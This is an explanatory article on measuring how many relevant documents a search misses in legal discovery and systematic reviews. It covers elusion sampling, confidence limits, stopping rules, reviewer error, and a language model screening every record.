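Suppose a company has 1,000,000 documents and a tool flags 40,000 of them as possibly relevant. The staff read all 40,000 and confirm that 9,000 are relevant. They now know that about 22% of the flagged documents are relevant, but not how many of the 960,000 rejected documents are.

The staff can't work out how many relevant documents the search missed from the flagged documents alone. Suppose two collections have the same 40,000 flagged documents, but the 960,000 rejected documents are all irrelevant in one and all relevant in the other. The staff would read the same pages and reach the same conclusions in both. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) use this argument to prove that a method that relies only on judgments of flagged documents, and has to be valid for any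 collection, can't rule out that every rejected document is relevant.

The tool's own scores aren't enough to estimate what a search has missed, because a relevant email that uses an unfamiliar code name gets a low score. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, \`Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, note that a score may measure similarity to earlier documents rather than a probability. Near the bottom of a ranking, scores may differ only in the seventh decimal place.

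### Sampling the rejected documents

The staff can estimate how many relevant documents the search missed by reading a random sample of the ones it rejected. Lawyers call this an elusion test, because elusion is the share of rejected documents that are relevant. At a minute per document, reading a sample of 3,000 takes 50 hours, while reading all 960,000 rejected documents would take 16,000.

Suppose the sample contains three relevant documents. Elusion is then about 0.1%, which suggests 960 missed documents in all. Recall is 9,000 out of 9,960, or about 90%.

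Another sample might easily have contained one or six relevant documents instead of three. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, so the tool may have missed from about 200 to 2,800 relevant documents, which would put recall between about 76% and 98%.

Lawyers often describe a sample of 2,400 documents as having a margin of error of 2 percentage points. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that this makes recall sound much more certain than it is, because the margin for recall can be several times larger. In the example, even a sample of 3,000 documents leaves a range of 22 points for recall.

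Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall either. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn against subtracting elusion from 100% and calling the result recall. In the example, that would give 99.9%. But if the staff had confirmed only 1,000 relevant documents and elusion were still 0.1%, recall would be 51%.

### When the sample contains nothing relevant

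A sample with no relevant documents doesn't show that the tool missed nothing. If a share *p* of the rejected documents is relevant, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With a clean sample of 3,000, the staff can be 95% confident that elusion is no higher than 0.1%. That still allows for up to about 960 missed documents.

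The limit rises quickly when relevant documents turn up, as the table shows. These limits allow a 5% risk of understating the number of missed documents, so the last one is slightly lower than the two-sided interval's upper limit of 2,800.

| Relevant documents in the sample of 3,000 | Best estimate of misses | 95% upper limit on misses | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 960 | 90% |
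| 1 | 320 | 1,520 | 86% |
| 2 | 640 | 2,010 | 82% |
| 3 | 960 | 2,480 | 78% |

An office that reports only its best estimate of recall has a reason to take a small sample, because a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a missed document. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) calls this a "perverse incentive". If 0.1% of the documents the tool rejected are relevant, a sample of 300 of them has a 74% chance of containing no relevant documents, and the office could then report an estimated recall of 100%. But by the rule of three, the tool might have missed as many as 9,600 documents, and recall might be as low as 48%.

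### Why rare documents need larger samples

Suppose the office wants to be 95% confident that recall is at least 90%. If it has found 9,000 relevant documents, it must show that it missed no more than 1,000. By the rule of three, it needs a sample of about 2,880 rejected documents that contains no relevant ones.

Now suppose relevant documents are ten times rarer, and the staff confirm only 900. They have to rule out more than 100 misses among the same 960,000 documents, which means reading a sample of about 28,800 and finding no relevant documents in it. That takes 480 hours.

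Estimating recall directly from a sample of the whole collection runs into the same difficulty. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that the popular sample size of 385 gives recall to within 5 points only if all 385 documents are relevant. To find 385 relevant documents, the staff would have to read about 3,850 at a prevalence of 10%, or about 38,500 at 1%.

A better sampling plan can reduce this work only so far. Suppose 1,000 relevant documents lie at random among the rejected ones. An auditor who opens none of them sees exactly what she would see if no relevant documents were there. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use this argument to set a minimum for any audit, even one that chooses each document based on what the earlier ones showed. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad search and a 5% risk of failing a perfect one, an audit in this example must read at least about 860 rejected documents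 on average. The simple random sample needs 2,880, so a better plan could save at most about 70% of the reading.

A good search can also fail the test by bad luck. If recall is 99%, there is about a one in four chance that the 2,880 documents include a relevant one. The office would then need a larger sample to show that recall is at least 90%.

The guarantee in a coverage audit of this kind assumes that the people reading the sample judge every document correctly, and that the office settles on the tool and the audit rules before anyone reads the sample. If the staff use the three missed documents to improve the tool, the new version will probably catch those three, so the old sample will show no misses even if the tool still misses hundreds of other documents. The staff need a fresh sample to test the new version.

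### When to stop reading a ranked list

In active learning, the reviewer decides when to stop, and the documents she hasn't read are rejected. A common rule is to stop after a run of irrelevant documents, say 50. Even if those 50 were a random sample of what remained, she could conclude only that fewer than about 6% of the remaining documents were relevant. With 960,000 left, she could be missing more than 57,000 relevant documents. A good ranking makes so many misses unlikely, but she can't tell from the run whether the ranking is good.

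Repke and colleagues tested 15 stopping methods on 81 real collections, most of them from systematic reviews, in 223 simulated screenings. The table gives results for three of the methods. The figures for the first two cover every setting the researchers tried, so they may understate how well the most cautious settings performed.

| When the reviewer stops | Average recall | Recall reached in nine out of ten cases |
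|---|---|---|
| After a fixed run of irrelevant records | 34% | 0% |
| When the rate of discovery flattens | 90% | 36% |
| When a statistical test supports 95% recall | Almost 100% | 99% |

The simpler rules often failed because relevant records turned up in bursts. The reviewer would find none for a while, and then the program would reach a new group of them.

The statistical test comes from *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020). The reviewer chooses a recall target and a confidence level. The test then calculates how likely her results would be if she had missed the target. She stops when that probability is low enough, for example below 5%.

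This was the only method of the 15 that never stopped short of its target, but it was slow. With a 95% target, reviewers who had already reached it would have gone on to read an average of 34% of the remaining records. A rule that accepts a 5% risk should fail occasionally, so a perfect record suggests that it is more cautious than necessary. Müller-Hansen helped write both the test and the evaluation, but the data come from many independent reviews.

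A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 points. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399" and to another stopping rule, which ends the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each relevant one found. That formula does not measure how many relevant documents remain.

*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* recommends that reviewers state both their recall target and their confidence in having reached it, but many don't. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* found 96 research reviews that had let software exclude records unread, and 57 of them did not report their stopping rule.

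### Stopping when the answer is clear

A reviewer may care more about reaching the right conclusion than about finding every document. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) presents a stopping rule for reviews of medical tests. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a test detects at least 75% of cases. After each relevant study, the reviewer updates the estimate of the test's accuracy and its 95% interval, and stops once the whole interval is above or below 75%.

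The researchers tried this on 135 questions from published reviews. The reviewer would have read about 26% of the documents on average and found only 42% of the relevant studies, but her conclusion would have matched the one from all the evidence 93% of the time. For a second measure, how often the test wrongly flags healthy people, she would have read 15% of the documents, and her conclusion would have matched the one from all the evidence 97% of the time.

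The "confidence" here applies to the conclusion and does not measure recall. It is also not guaranteed, because the method assumes that the estimates roughly follow a normal distribution, which may not hold with only a few studies, and because checking the interval after every study creates repeated opportunities for error. A rule that stopped when discoveries tailed off saved about as much reading on the 75% question and matched the full evidence more often, 98% of the time. The new rule clearly saved more reading time only on the question about false positives.

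Under the stopping rule in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026), a reviewer keeps reading only while the next document is expected to be worth more than it costs to read. Suppose a patent adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that an earlier invention rules out her client's application. She plans to recommend applying, and if she is wrong, the client will be £50,000 worse off than with the right advice. If the next document has a 1 in 5,000 chance of revealing the earlier invention, reading it is worth £10 on average, so she should read it if that costs £5.

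Under the published rule, she would stop. The rule multiplies £50,000 by 20% to get the value of knowing the truth, then multiplies that by 1 in 5,000, which gives £2. But the 1 in 5,000 already allows for the possibility that no earlier invention exists, so the rule counts that possibility twice and can end the search too soon. It still generally did better than rules based on recall in the researchers' tests, which used costs and benefits they chose.

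Both approaches work only when the search is meant to settle a decision. A patent adviser needs only one decisive document, but a company that has to hand over its relevant documents can't stop searching just because it has learned the answer.

### Having a model decide on every record

In *Every Record or Rank and Stop?*, Malik and Goodlad, who work for a consultancy, propose doing without a stopping point. Instead, a language model assesses every record for inclusion and logs a reason. They tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. On four medical reviews with 1,268 records, it kept all 100 abstracts that people had kept. On a larger set of 38 topics, it kept 191 of 202 relevant records, or 94.6%.

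This leaves no unread records at the bottom of a ranking, but the model still missed 11 relevant records because their abstracts lacked the term needed to judge their relevance. The model gave a decision and a reason for each, but in a real review nobody would have checked these exclusions. Even the perfect score on 100 abstracts is consistent, by the rule of three, with a model that misses up to 3% of such records.

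The tool in the million-document example has also made a decision on every document, and it rejected 960,000 of them. The office needs the same random sample to find out how many of those rejections are wrong. Staff could also use logged reasons to find the records that the model excluded for lack of information, and look up the full text.

### Errors the sample won't reveal

The people who read the sample can miss relevant documents too, especially when only three in 3,000 are relevant. Overlooking one of the three lowers the estimate from 960 to 640, which makes the search look better. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari offer a correction for readers who are known to recognise at least a certain share of relevant documents. If that share is 70%, the office divides the upper limit of 2,480 by 0.7. The limit rises to about 3,540, and the guaranteed recall falls from 78% to 72%.

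The office could estimate that share by mixing documents already confirmed as relevant into the sample. This also helps hide which documents the tool rejected. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software company Relativity, recommend that readers judge the sample without knowing the original marks. The readers should then recheck any disagreements and log every answer they change.

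False alarms also inflate the estimate of misses. A reader who wrongly marks one irrelevant document in 1,000 as relevant would add about three to the count of relevant documents in the sample and double the estimate. Fixing this takes little work, because a second person has to reread only the few documents marked relevant.

An elusion test also leaves out the 31,000 flagged documents that the staff read and rejected. In the Redgrave study, Cormack and Grossman found that first-pass reviewers had rejected about a third of the documents an expert considered relevant. If the same happened here, the 31,000 would include another 4,500 relevant documents, and recall would be about 62%, even if all 9,000 confirmed documents were relevant. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, therefore recommends sampling the documents that people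 accepted and rejected as well as those nobody read.

Recall counts every document equally, although one email may decide a case. Roitblat argues in *FOMO* (2021) that lawyers are looking for information, so missing 20% of the relevant documents does little harm if the other 80% cover the same topics. He found that a fairly small number of documents was enough to cover every topic at least once, and that reading in ranked order did not change this. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) extends the argument by estimating the chance that the missed documents contain a new topic.

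This is reassuring about common topics. If 1% of the relevant documents discuss a faulty valve, the 9,000 that the staff found will almost certainly include some of them, provided the tool misses documents roughly at random. But if people used a code name for a topic, the tool could miss every document about it. A sample of 3,000 rejected documents is also unlikely to include a single decisive email, because each rejected document has about a 0.3% chance of being selected.

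Finally, the estimate covers only the documents and the question that the office gave the tool. It does not count documents lost in an earlier keyword search or important information that nobody asked about. The office can ask the people reading the sample to report such information, since those 3,000 documents may be the only ones of the 960,000 that anyone reads.
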